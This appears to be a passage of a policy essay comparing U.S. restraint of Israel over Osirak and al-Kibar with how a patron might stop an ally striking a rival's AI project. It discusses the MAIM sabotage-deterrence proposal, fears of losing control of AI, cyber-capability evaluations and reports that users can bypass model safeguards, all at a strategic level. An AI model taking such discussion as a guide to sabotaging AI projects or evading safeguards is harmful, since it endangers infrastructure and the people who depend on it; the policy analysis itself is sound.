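Osirak was only one of the reasons the suspension lasted until 17 August. According to JTA's *U.S. to See if Cease-fire Holds Before Resuming Delivery of F-16s*, Reagan had looked set to release the four aircraft on 17 July. That day Israel bombed the Beirut headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization, and he kept them back and later withheld others, for a total of fourteen F-16s and two F-15s by August. On its own, the attack on the reactor seems to have delayed four aircraft by about five weeks.

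When Haig ended the suspension, he said the United States had neither sought nor received an assurance about how Israel would use its aircraft or a promise to consult before future military action (JTA's *Israeli Envoy Denies Deal Was Made to Lift Embargo on Planes*). Vance had at least obtained a promise of consultation in Seoul. Haig also said the suspension had served its purpose by expressing American "discomfort" (NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan allows delivery of fighters to Israel*).

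### Al-Kibar, 2007

In April 2007 Meir Dagan, head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, brought White House officials photographs taken inside a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert near the Euphrates. They showed a reactor nearly ready to operate, of a type North Korea had used to make plutonium. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor.

Bush recalls in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), that the CIA had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because it had not found a plant for separating plutonium. After the failure to find illicit weapons in Iraq, he did not want to attack another country on an uncertain finding. Vice President Dick Cheney argued for an American strike, but by his own account nobody else at the decisive meeting agreed with him.

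On 13 July Bush told Olmert that he preferred to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it, with force in reserve. Olmert found this "very disturbing". According to *Tested by Zion* (2013) by Elliott Abrams, a White House official who followed the conversation, Olmert replied that Israel would act if the United States would not.

Bush's substitute addressed Israel's fear better than Carter's had, since it included a possible American attack. But it required going public, which would have lost Israel the advantage of surprise and allowed Syria to stall in negotiations while it fuelled the reactor. The offer might have looked better if Bush had promised to bomb the site by a fixed date unless Syria complied, but doubts about the intelligence made him unwilling to make that promise.

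Bush did not threaten Olmert, although Robert Gates, then defence secretary, had wanted him to say that an Israeli attack would put the whole relationship with the United States at risk. In his memoir *Duty* (2014), Gates concludes that by not giving the Israelis a red light, Bush gave them a green one. Bush had military aid he could have threatened to withhold. On 16 August the two governments signed a memorandum on $30 billion of it over ten years.

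Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on the night of 5–6 September. Israel said nothing, so that President Bashar al-Assad could deny that he had lost anything that called for retaliation. Bush wanted to go public eventually and use the disclosure against Syria, but he agreed to secrecy when Olmert asked for it. American officials spoke publicly only on 24 April 2008, when the CIA briefed Congress. They said that Israel had made its own decision and had neither asked for a green light nor received one. Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018.

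The silence gave Syria less reason to retaliate, which helped protect both Israel and the United States from a wider war. It also ruled out punishing Israel, since Washington could hardly suspend arms deliveries without explaining why. Nothing suggests that Bush wanted to punish Israel. He wrote that Olmert had done what he thought necessary, and the raid restored Bush's confidence in Israel after its disappointing war in Lebanon the year before.

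### What the two cases have in common

| Question | Osirak, 1981 | Al-Kibar, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Did Israel need American help? | Not for the raid, since it already owned the aircraft | No, though it asked the United States to strike instead |
| Did Washington know in time? | It knew of the intention from July 1980 but not the date, and the new administration had lost track of the warnings | Yes, Olmert told Bush about eight weeks before |
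| Did it offer a substitute that Israel believed in? | No, Begin distrusted diplomacy with France and Italy | No, Olmert rejected public diplomacy backed by a possible use of force |
| Did it punish Israel afterwards? | Lightly, with a UN condemnation and delayed aircraft | No, it helped to keep the attack secret |

Knowing in time does not seem to have been enough to stop an attack. Bush knew more than Reagan's officials did, but Israel attacked in both cases. Neither president offered Israel a good substitute for attacking, which fits Pressman's condition that a patron may have to supply one. But neither seriously threatened Israel either, so we can't tell from these cases whether a good substitute or a threat would have worked alone.

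Israel turned out not to need American protection from retaliation in either case. Iraq was at war with Iran and poorly placed to open another front, and Assad chose not to respond. A client that expects not to need its patron's protection has less to lose by defying it.

In 2025 Israel faced a larger and better defended nuclear programme in Iran, and American objections delayed its attack by weeks but did not prevent it. The New York Times reported that April that Israel had planned to attack as early as May, with American help, and that President Donald Trump had declined in order to negotiate first. In late May Trump said he had told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that an attack would be inappropriate while talks continued. Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks was due. On 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant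 at Fordow, which was probably too deep for Israeli bombs. Trump later claimed to have been very much in charge of the Israeli attack, so it is uncertain how firmly he still objected by June. He had more success once the fighting was over. On 24 June he publicly told Israel to bring its pilots home, and it cut a planned retaliatory raid down to one small strike. When the two countries attacked Iran together in February 2026, the United States was no longer trying to hold Israel back.

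### Does light punishment weaken later threats?

A client that attacks and suffers almost no penalty may conclude that its patron's next threat is empty. Israel's actions in the year after the Osirak strike seem to support this. It bombed Beirut while Washington was still holding back the first four F-16s, extended its law to the Golan Heights in December and invaded Lebanon the following June.

After the Golan law, the United States suspended talks on strategic cooperation and, by Begin's account, cancelled $300 million in arms purchases and other financial benefits. Begin summoned Lewis, called this the third American punishment in six months and asked whether Israel was "a banana republic". He said that anyone who threatened his government would find it "deaf to his threats".

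But the sequence doesn't show that a heavier penalty in June would have prevented the later actions. Begin had strong reasons for each of them, and he complained that the punishments were excessive rather than dismissing them as trivial. The Wilson Center's account of the missed warnings attributes Washington's loss of influence partly to a bitter dispute with Israel over American arms sales to Saudi Arabia, so by that account too much friction was part of the problem.

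Another objection is that these patrons did not mind the outcome very much. Reagan wrote in his diary that he could understand Begin's fear and was "not turning on Israel". In *The President's News Conference* (Reagan, 1981) a week later, he said that other options had existed but that Israel "had reason for concern". By 1991 Cheney, as defence secretary, was praising the raid for making the American war against Iraq easier. If a patron punishes an attack lightly because it half approves, the light punishment is weak evidence of how it would respond to an attack it opposed.

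The CIA (1981) judged in July that the raid had badly weakened Washington's ability to get Arabs and Israelis to negotiate. Reagan evidently thought that a long quarrel with Israel would do more damage, or at least would not repair it.

Later events suggest that Osirak had a limited effect on the credibility of American threats. After Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon, Reagan held up a sale of 75 F-16s and deliveries slipped by eleven months, according to JTA's *U.S. to Sell F-16 Planes to Israel; Deliveries Will Start October 1986*, a much larger penalty than the one for Osirak. In 1991, when restraint mattered a great deal to Washington, Israel stayed out of the Gulf War. This fits Daryl Press's argument in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge a threat mostly by the other side's present power and interests, and little by whether it kept its word before. But Press studied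 threats between adversaries, and allies may pay more attention to each other's past behavior.

Light punishment may matter more when the client is considering the same kind of attack again. Israel could learn from 1981 that Washington would condemn a raid on a hostile state's reactor and then forgive it, without concluding that Washington would forgive every kind of attack. When Olmert told Bush in 2007 that Israel would act, he had that precedent and faced no explicit threat. The records don't show how much the precedent influenced him, and he might have gone ahead even if Reagan had withheld aircraft for a year.

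### Arguing that the strike will fail

A patron can also try to persuade its client that an attack would not work. This would have been a reasonable argument in 1981, though Lewis's summary of the December talking points does not include it.

Many specialists think the Osirak raid spurred Iraq to seek nuclear weapons, though President Bill Clinton later said that it had kept Saddam from developing nuclear power (quoted by USC Dornsife). The Duelfer Report, the American investigation of Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, found that losing the reactor and failing to replace it had pushed Iraq into more secret work on enriching uranium (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005). Iraqi sources suggest that Iraq had no active bomb programme before the raid and began a covert one because of it.

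Both sides can be partly right. Enrichment was a harder and slower route to a bomb, so the raid may have delayed Iraq technically while making its leaders more determined. Osirak was also poorly suited to producing plutonium and was under French supervision and international inspection, so losing it set Iraq back less than Israel claimed. Iraq was nevertheless close to being able to build a bomb by 1991, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped it. Without that war, the raid might have a much worse reputation.

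The argument would probably not have stopped Begin. He feared that Iraq would have a bomb within a few years, so even a short delay could be worthwhile to him, and nobody in 1981 could point to the programme Iraq later pursued. American experts had also told him they broadly shared his assessment of the danger. The argument would have been weaker still in 2007, when Syria depended on North Korean help for a single secret reactor. Syria levelled the site after the raid and is not known to have built another.

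## How an attack on an AI project would differ

Iraq and Syria were fairly weak states, and Israel had a single reactor to destroy in each. A client that wanted to stop a rival's AI project would probably be attacking China or, if it were on China's side, the United States. Both have nuclear weapons and many data centres, the buildings full of computer chips where companies train and run AI models.

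A state could fear such a project because the rival might use a very capable AI to develop weapons that nobody else could match, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Both fears rest largely on the idea of an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation builds a better one. A country that started this first might turn a lead of a few months into one that its rivals could never close. In Levy's terms, the motive for attacking is preventive, and it is unusually strong because the expected shift in power is large and fast.

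Not everyone expects so large a shift. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon argues that no state could rely on AI to destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, partly because it could not test such an attack beforehand. That should reassure a nuclear power, but it is less reassuring for a client that has no nuclear weapons and depends on its patron's. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so even a mistaken fear could lead to an attack.

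### The MAIM proposal and its critics

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to be the only one with superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think the prospect of sabotage can discourage such a bid. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack.

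The paper describes actions that escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities, which could include threats to targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly would give the other side chances to back down. The paper also recommends that states tell each other what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, and work towards inspections.

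Critics doubt that a state could tell when to attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is unmistakable. By contrast, models already do part of AI research, and their share can grow gradually without crossing an obvious line.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), which David Abecassis wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the more damaging objection that sabotage would only cause delay. Developers can go back to an earlier saved version of their model. The essay cites an estimate that Stuxnet, the computer worm that reporters have widely attributed to the United States and Israel, affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis had seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides' projects but never stopped them. If an attacker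 can threaten only delay, a state that expects to win lasting security may accept the risk.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer both objections. They accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say this comes from the race itself and would be worse without MAIM. They propose intelligence recursion as a usable red line, and argue that a vaguer one can still deter, as with American warnings that a destructive enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. They also say MAIM would be useful even against a state that kept racing, because the state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would reveal its intentions.

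Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. He assumes that the United States is the leader and China the attacker, and multiplies three probabilities: 70 per cent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, 60 per cent that China would attack if it expected this, and 60 per cent that the United States would back down if attacked. The figures are personal judgements, but they show that someone can take the proposal seriously and still expect it to fail.

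### Allies who act alone

This debate is about rivals and hardly covers allies who act alone. Delaney applies the reasoning to any pair of rival countries, and MIRI explicitly leaves out cases in which a third party makes the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to discussing them when they say that "even allies" would be gravely concerned if a state began an intelligence recursion, since they too would suffer if that state lost control of it. They also suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A middle power allied to the United States could reason the same way about China, though it could hope to share in American progress.

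An older proposal does involve a coalition. In 2023 MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. He was thinking of enforcement against outsiders, so the proposal leaves open what the others should do when only one member wants to bomb.

The omission matters because under MAIM, states use limited attacks partly to send messages. Hendrycks and Khoja say that when talks have failed, a state can use an early act of sabotage to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. The meaning may be clear enough between two states, but if a client carries out the sabotage, the rival may think that the patron has escalated and respond to a message the patron never sent. Vague red lines add to the danger, because each member of a coalition can decide for itself that the rival has crossed one.

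### Could a client act without its patron?

AI models now provide some of the skill that a middle power would once have had to train or borrow for a cyberattack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these abilities. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models managed apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and began completing expert-level ones, which usually require ten years of experience, in 2025. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of AISI's simulations of a complete cyberattack. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

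GPT-5.5 is a closed model, which users can reach only through its developer, so the American government could press the company to cut off an ally. Open-weight models are harder to control. Their weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does, are public, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that these models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily get around their safeguards.

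A patron that withdrew its best models would therefore set its client back by months at most. Both open models come from Chinese companies, so a client might even use a rival's technology against that rival. China could stop the release of new models but could not recall those already published.

These tests measure skill at set tasks, which is only part of what an attack would need. The client would also have to know which systems matter and how to get into them, and the rival would be defending them, probably with better AI than the client has. A capable middle power could probably try to disrupt a major AI project without its patron's help, but AISI's results don't show that it could do lasting damage.

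A physical attack would be harder than Israel's air raids on Iraq and Syria, because few middle powers could hit targets deep inside China or the United States with conventional weapons. They would also be attacking a nuclear power, so even a client that needed no help with the raid would very likely need its patron's protection afterwards. Data centres that Chinese or American companies run in third countries are easier to reach.

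### What outsiders can see

In 2007 a few photographs from inside the building at al-Kibar convinced American officials that it held a reactor. Photographs of a data centre would show much less. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why states may misjudge each other's progress:

- Chips and buildings are the easiest things to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025 because it needed far less computing than they expected.
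- A breakthrough may come faster than intelligence agencies can detect and interpret it.
- The work is spread over many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States.
- Close spying looks like theft of secrets, so it may provoke the rival and encourage it to hide more.

A state can therefore make either of two mistakes. In Arnold's example, American officials see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence, or they miss a new design and do nothing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that inspection would not easily solve this because the military and civilian uses of AI are so entangled that inspectors would have to look deep into both military and commercial secrets. Even a developer cannot fully predict what its next model will do, and it may find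 ways to improve the model after training.

This would make it harder for a patron and client to agree. Bush and Olmert agreed that Syria had a reactor but disagreed about what to do. Allies assessing an AI project might not even agree on what it was, and a client that feared the rival more than its patron did would probably give more weight to ambiguous signs.

The source of an attack may be equally unclear. Mueller notes that a large physical strike would be obvious, while cyberattacks and other sabotage might stay hidden. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it wouldn't know who was responsible. That may be true between rivals, but a patron that can't tell whether its client carried out an attack will find it hard to punish the client. The rival may also blame the patron, especially if the patron is more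 powerful and has better-known cyber forces. Secrecy could also reduce tension, as Israel's silence after bombing al-Kibar did, although Syria had little doubt about who was responsible.

### How quickly the danger could grow

AISI also estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, and newer models have since exceeded its projections.

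At 4.7 months per doubling, the length of task that models can handle would grow about fivefold in eleven months, the time between Begin's appeal to Carter and the raid on Osirak. It would grow about 2.4 times in the six months for which Kennedy put off a decision on Chiang's aircraft. At the same rate, an open model that lags by four to seven months would handle tasks roughly a half to a third as long. But these figures describe cyber skill, and progress towards superintelligence may not keep the same pace.

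Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections an intelligence recursion would last months to years. They are answering Abecassis, who on their account argues that it could take days to weeks, too short a time for a rival to respond. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, allies would have some time to argue, though perhaps less than Carter's officials had. If Abecassis is right, a client that wanted to be sure of stopping the project would have to attack before the recursion began, when the evidence was weakest.

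The speed of AI development also changes the value of a delay. Begin could hope that bombing a reactor would gain years. Sabotage that delayed an AI project by only six months might still seem worthwhile to a client if it let the client's own side catch up, but the client would soon face the same choice again.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Data centres have already become targets. On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three sites belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) quotes Amazon confirming that two sites in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck", while a drone that landed nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute,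 which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Iran said it had targeted Amazon's facilities.

The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power. Amazon divides its region in the Emirates into three zones so that a failure in one leaves the others running, but two of the three went offline. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that the attacks disrupted about 60 services. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes banking and payments as among the activities affected.

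Iran's attacks show that a middle power can put large data centres out of action. They do not show that it could stop an AI project inside a well-defended great power, because Iran was retaliating in an open war and hit ordinary commercial sites in neighbouring countries. The attacks also show that the damage reaches people who have nothing to do with the quarrel. A client that hit a shared site would anger the host country and the site's customers as well as the rival, unless developers had put their most sensitive projects in remote places, as the MAIM paper advises.

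### When the patron is racing too

The United States had a large nuclear arsenal long before it asked Israel to be patient about Osirak, and it had nothing to gain from Iraq's reactor. With AI, a patron may be trying to build the same technology as the rival. A client told to wait could suspect that its patron wants time to win the race, or wants to protect its own data centres from retaliation.

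The client would have some reason for this suspicion. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the AI industry more resilient to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint and assurances instead of threats of preventive war. Both approaches could make everyone safer, but the client would have to trust the strongest countries to manage a race it has little chance of winning. The patron's warning could still be sincere even if its motive is selfish, because a patron whose own data centres are exposed has good reason to oppose an attack.

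The patron's project may also frighten the client directly. An essay from the research organisation Forethought considers how middle powers such as Britain and Japan could avoid being left powerless if American companies develop superintelligence. It suggests that, at a late stage, these countries demand "kill switches" on American data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if Washington cut off their access to advanced AI. The author admits that another proposal, selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States, is far outside normal politics, and kill switches surely are too. Still, a client might have reason to consider attacking its patron's AI project, while none of the clients in the older cases had reason to consider attacking their patrons' weapons.

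### An AI project compared with a reactor

| Point of comparison | Osirak and al-Kibar | A leading AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Site | One fixed building | Large fixed sites, but several of them |
| Scarce inputs | Nuclear fuel and foreign equipment | Advanced chips and a great deal of electricity |
| What an attack destroys | The reactor, which takes years to replace | Chips and buildings, but not copies of the model |
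| Expertise | A small programme that relied on foreign help | Many researchers, spread over companies and countries |
| Signs of progress | Construction and fuel deliveries | Partly visible in buildings and chips, partly hidden in software |
| Deadline for attacking | Before the reactor started up | No agreed point |
| Civilian use | Limited | Extensive, sometimes on the same machines |

AI projects most resemble nuclear programmes in their physical equipment. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the biggest data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues compare those chips to enriched uranium, since both are scarce physical goods that governments can track. This vulnerability may not last. Delaney notes that a determined state could, with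 time and money, harden its sites or spread training across many of them.

Unlike the Osirak reactor, a model's weights can be copied, because they are a computer file, and a developer can keep copies in several places. Bombing a data centre before training ends could destroy the work done so far, or at least the machines needed to continue it. Once training ends, the model can run anywhere that has enough suitable chips. A thief can also copy the file and leave the original in place, so a state that fears being left behind may prefer stealing a model to destroying one.

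The people working on an AI project would also be harder to stop. Iran's raid in 1980 sent Iraq's French and Italian technicians home for months. An AI company's researchers could carry on elsewhere, and rival companies in the same country would be doing similar work. Iraq's knowledge also survived the 1981 raid, as its later secret enrichment effort shows, but Iraq had far less knowledge to build on than an AI project would.

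China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s may be the better historical comparison in these respects. It had several sites, which American analysts partly misunderstood, and it belonged to a large country that could rebuild. Robert Johnson of the State Department objected that the United States could not be sure of destroying everything. His objection would apply more strongly to an AI project, because its most valuable product fits on a set of disks.

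## Which levers would hold an ally set on striking an AI project

A short calculation shows why some levers would work better than others on a client that wants to strike a rival's AI project. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the client strikes when

(s − w)V > C + K

- s is the chance that the strike removes the danger.
- w is the chance that something else removes it if the client waits.
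- V is what the client thinks is at stake.
- C is what the strike would cost the client even if the patron stood by it.
- K is what the patron will take away if the client goes ahead, including its protection.

| Situation | (s − w)V | C + K | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.6, w = 0.2, V = 100, C = 15, K = 10 | 40 | 25 | Strike |
| The patron raises K to 30 | 40 | 45 | Wait |
| K is still 30, but V is 300 | 120 | 45 | Strike |
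| V is 300, and a substitute raises w to 0.5 | 30 | 45 | Wait |
| V is 300, w is 0.2 again, and the patron cuts s to 0.3 | 30 | 45 | Wait |

A given penalty deters less as the stakes rise. A penalty of 30 is enough when V is 100, but it would have to exceed 105 when V is 300. A substitute remains effective because its effect grows with the stakes. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the gain from striking by 30 when V is 100 and by 90 when V is 300. The effect of making the strike less likely to succeed also grows with V.

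Even so, a substitute that is almost as good as striking may not be enough to restrain the client. If s is 0.6 and w is 0.5, the client will still strike once V passes 450. To leave it no reason to strike, however frightened it is, w must be at least as high as s. A government that thinks the rival's AI could destroy it will put V very high.

The client also acts on its own estimates. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the patron will impose a penalty of 60, it will treat that penalty as 30.

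### Withholding help with the attack

A patron can lower a strike's chance of success by withholding help. The United States kept Israeli jets out of Iraq in 1991 partly by withholding identification codes, and Chiang's commandos could not reach China's nuclear sites without American transport. For a strike on an AI project, the patron could withhold intelligence, since it probably knows better than the client which data centres the developer is using and where the developer keeps copies of the model.

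How much that matters depends on what the client can do by itself. Israel's military chief said in June that Israel could strike Iran alone but preferred to preserve its partnership with the United States (Ettinger 2026, *Netanyahu says Trump pressed him to curb Israel's response to Iranian attacks*). A client with good hackers might likewise manage a first attack on an AI project alone, but would find it harder to keep up a campaign that stopped the project from recovering.

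Withholding intelligence may also backfire. A client that no longer sees the patron's reports has to guess how close the rival is, and a frightened government may assume the worst. The patron would do better to withhold details that would help an attack and keep sharing its general assessment, especially any evidence that the developer could restore its model from copies. Such evidence would lower the client's estimate of s, unless the patron had its own AI project and the client suspected it of exaggerating the evidence.

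### Refusing protection from retaliation

Events in 2026 suggest that refusing protection can stop a client that already has the means to attack. In early June Netanyahu wanted to hit back at Iran, and Trump urged him to allow time for diplomacy. An American official said that Netanyahu had "pseudo agreed" (Israel National News, *Netanyahu agrees to hold off on Iran strike after call With Trump*, 2026). Eichner (2026), in *Behind Israel's halted Iran strike*, reports that Israel had dozens of jets ready for a much wider attack but halted the strike after Trump warned that it would stand alone if it escalated.

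That autumn Netanyahu wanted to start a new round of fighting. The reported target was Iran's alleged chemical weapons capabilities, and The Daily Beast's *Trump Deals Brutal Blow to Desperate Ally* says Trump questioned how imminent that threat was. The plan therefore looks closer to a preventive attack than Israel's planned retaliation in 1991 did. Infokava's *Netanyahu backed off striking Iran after failing to get Trump's support* relays an Associated Press report that Netanyahu spent weeks asking for Trump's approval. A regional diplomat told the AP that Netanyahu was prepared to act alone but wanted American help defending Israel against a counterattack. The Trump administration resisted, and Netanyahu held back.

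Israel needed that help because the war had strained its stock of defensive munitions, according to a CNN report relayed in Business Today's *Netanyahu wanted to attack Iran before elections*.

This evidence is recent and comes mostly from unnamed officials. Other things besides Trump's refusal were also holding Netanyahu back. Before the election of 27 October, the head of Israel's armed forces had warned his American counterpart that an attack could disrupt the vote, and Netanyahu's bloc then lost its majority. America's allies in the region were lobbying hard against a strike.

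A client that openly attacked China would need its patron's protection far more than Israel did against Iran. That dependence is probably the patron's strongest lever against a bombing raid or missile strike. It is a much weaker lever against covert sabotage, because a client that expects to stay hidden may not expect retaliation.

The client may also doubt that its patron would stand aside, particularly if the patron has troops on the client's territory. A partial refusal would frighten the client less than complete abandonment, but it would be easier to believe because the patron could bear to carry it out. The patron could say privately that it would still defend the client against invasion or nuclear attack, but would not join in any exchange of cyberattacks or replace data centres that the client lost.

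### Cutting off models, cloud services and chips

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The government feared that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use the model to find and exploit software flaws. The order was not meant to pressure an ally, but it shows that Washington can cut allies off from an American model almost at once.

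The order was also blunt. It covered foreigners everywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreigners, so it turned both models off for everyone. Some trusted American firms regained access two weeks later, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by 1 July the Commerce Department was ready to lift the controls.

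Developers have begun to check who uses their strongest models, which could make it easier for a patron to single out one ally. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that American public-sector security teams must pass a verification programme before they can use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud. Some organisations in an earlier trial reported finding at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July, by their own count. Anthropic has not said how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed.

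Allies use such models too. In *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, OpenAI lists NATO's communications agency, the European Union's cyber agency, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the users of its cyber models. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month (tokens are the small pieces of text a model reads and writes).

These organisations use the models for defence, so cutting them off would also hurt the patron. NATO's networks are partly America's own, and losing the models would weaken them just when the rival might retaliate. The patron could withdraw models from the client's offensive teams only, but a defensive team that can find a flaw in order to fix it can also exploit it.

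Such threats also encourage allies to find other models. TechRadar's *'You want to control your own AI'* quotes Shalev Hulio, co-founder of the Israeli spyware company NSO Group, telling governments not to risk "that somebody will wake up one day and shut their model". Hulio now sells AI systems to governments, so he benefits from this fear, but the fear is reasonable given the Anthropic order. TechRadar also credits his company with detecting an attack by Chinese hackers who used open-source models to break into Taiwanese government agencies. If that account is right, attackers can already do serious damage without a restricted American model.

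The American government's legal authority is also uncertain. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that three official opinions between 2009 and 2014 treated the remote use of software as outside export controls. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the Anthropic order.

Chips are easier to regulate, but Washington has given up some of its control over what allies can buy. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips across much of the world. The Trump administration never enforced it, and a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed its worldwide licensing system (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

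The new rule mainly restricts how much computing power data centres in other countries can provide to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that buyers there would pass them on. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a procedure for adding more countries, which Washington might be able to use against an ally. But using a rule about diversion to punish an ally for its military plans would invite another lawsuit.

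American officials also disagreed about whether to issue the rule. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it, although the Commerce Department issued it. Pressman found that patrons whose leaders disagree are worse at restraining allies. An ally threatened with a chip ban could seek support from the departments that opposed the ban and the companies that would lose sales.

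Even with a united government behind it, a chip ban would work slowly, because the client's existing chips would keep working for years, like the F-16s that Israel already owned in 1981. Rented computing power is more like the oil and dollars that Britain needed within weeks in 1956, because the provider can cut it off the same day. A cloud cut-off is therefore the better lever against a client that is about to act, at least if that client relies on American providers.

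Some clients could retaliate. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce them. A quarrel with either could also damage America's AI industry, which could give them some leverage over Washington, much as Park's troops in Vietnam gave him some leverage over Johnson.

Cutting a client off from advanced AI could also increase its fear of being left behind, which may be why it wants to strike. A threat to cut it off avoids this problem only if the patron also promises a secure share of its own AI to a client that waits.

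### Offering another way to stop the project

The patron could try to get the rival to accept limits on its project that outsiders can check. These limits would raise w without an attack. Past talks between the United States and China give a client little reason to expect such limits soon.

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the first formal talks between the two countries on AI, held in Switzerland in 2024. The Chinese delegates dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that China naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. Later that year, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. But in May 2026, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington,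 said there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This agreement would limit how the two countries use AI in war but would not stop either from building a more powerful system. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). China has also objected to the new American chip rule and would probably want such controls eased in return for any limits of its own.

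The calculation shows roughly how confident a client must be that verified limits will come in time. Suppose V is 300, s is 0.6, and C and K together come to 45. The client will wait only if w is at least 0.45. If verified limits would raise w from 0.2 to 0.6, the client must think there is at least a 62.5 per cent chance that the limits will come in time. An even chance would raise w only to 0.4, so the client would strike.

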